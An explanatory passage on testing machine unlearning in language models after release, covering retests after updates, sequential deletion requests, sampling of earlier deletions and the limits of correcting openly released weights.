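A hosted model needs further testing after release because the developer keeps changing it, and each new round of training can restore unlearned knowledge. The developer should run black-box metrics on the forget set after every update, and a quantization test whenever the precision or format changes. A full relearning test is worth repeating when the weights have changed substantially or the developer starts to offer fine-tuning.

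Granting a second deletion request could undo the first, because many unlearning methods also train on the retain set, which can bring back forgotten material. Varying the size of the forget set, as TOFU and MUSE do, shows how well a method handles one large request, but not whether earlier deletions last when more requests follow.

Adding a prompt for each request would avoid this problem, but it would only suppress the information, and Dorna and colleagues consider prompt-based methods impractical as requests accumulate.

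If a developer handles 100 requests one at a time and tests every deletion so far after each one, it will run 5,050 tests in all. Handling requests in batches reduces the number of rounds, and the developer can test a random sample of earlier deletions in each round. If none of 60 randomly chosen deletions has come undone, then probably fewer than 5% of all the earlier deletions have. A relearning test that wrongly fails 10% of clean results, as in the invented example, would raise about ten false alarms in 100 successful deletions, so the developer should repeat a failed test before unlearning the same data again.

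Once a model's weights are openly released, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who kept the old version can still extract the data from it.
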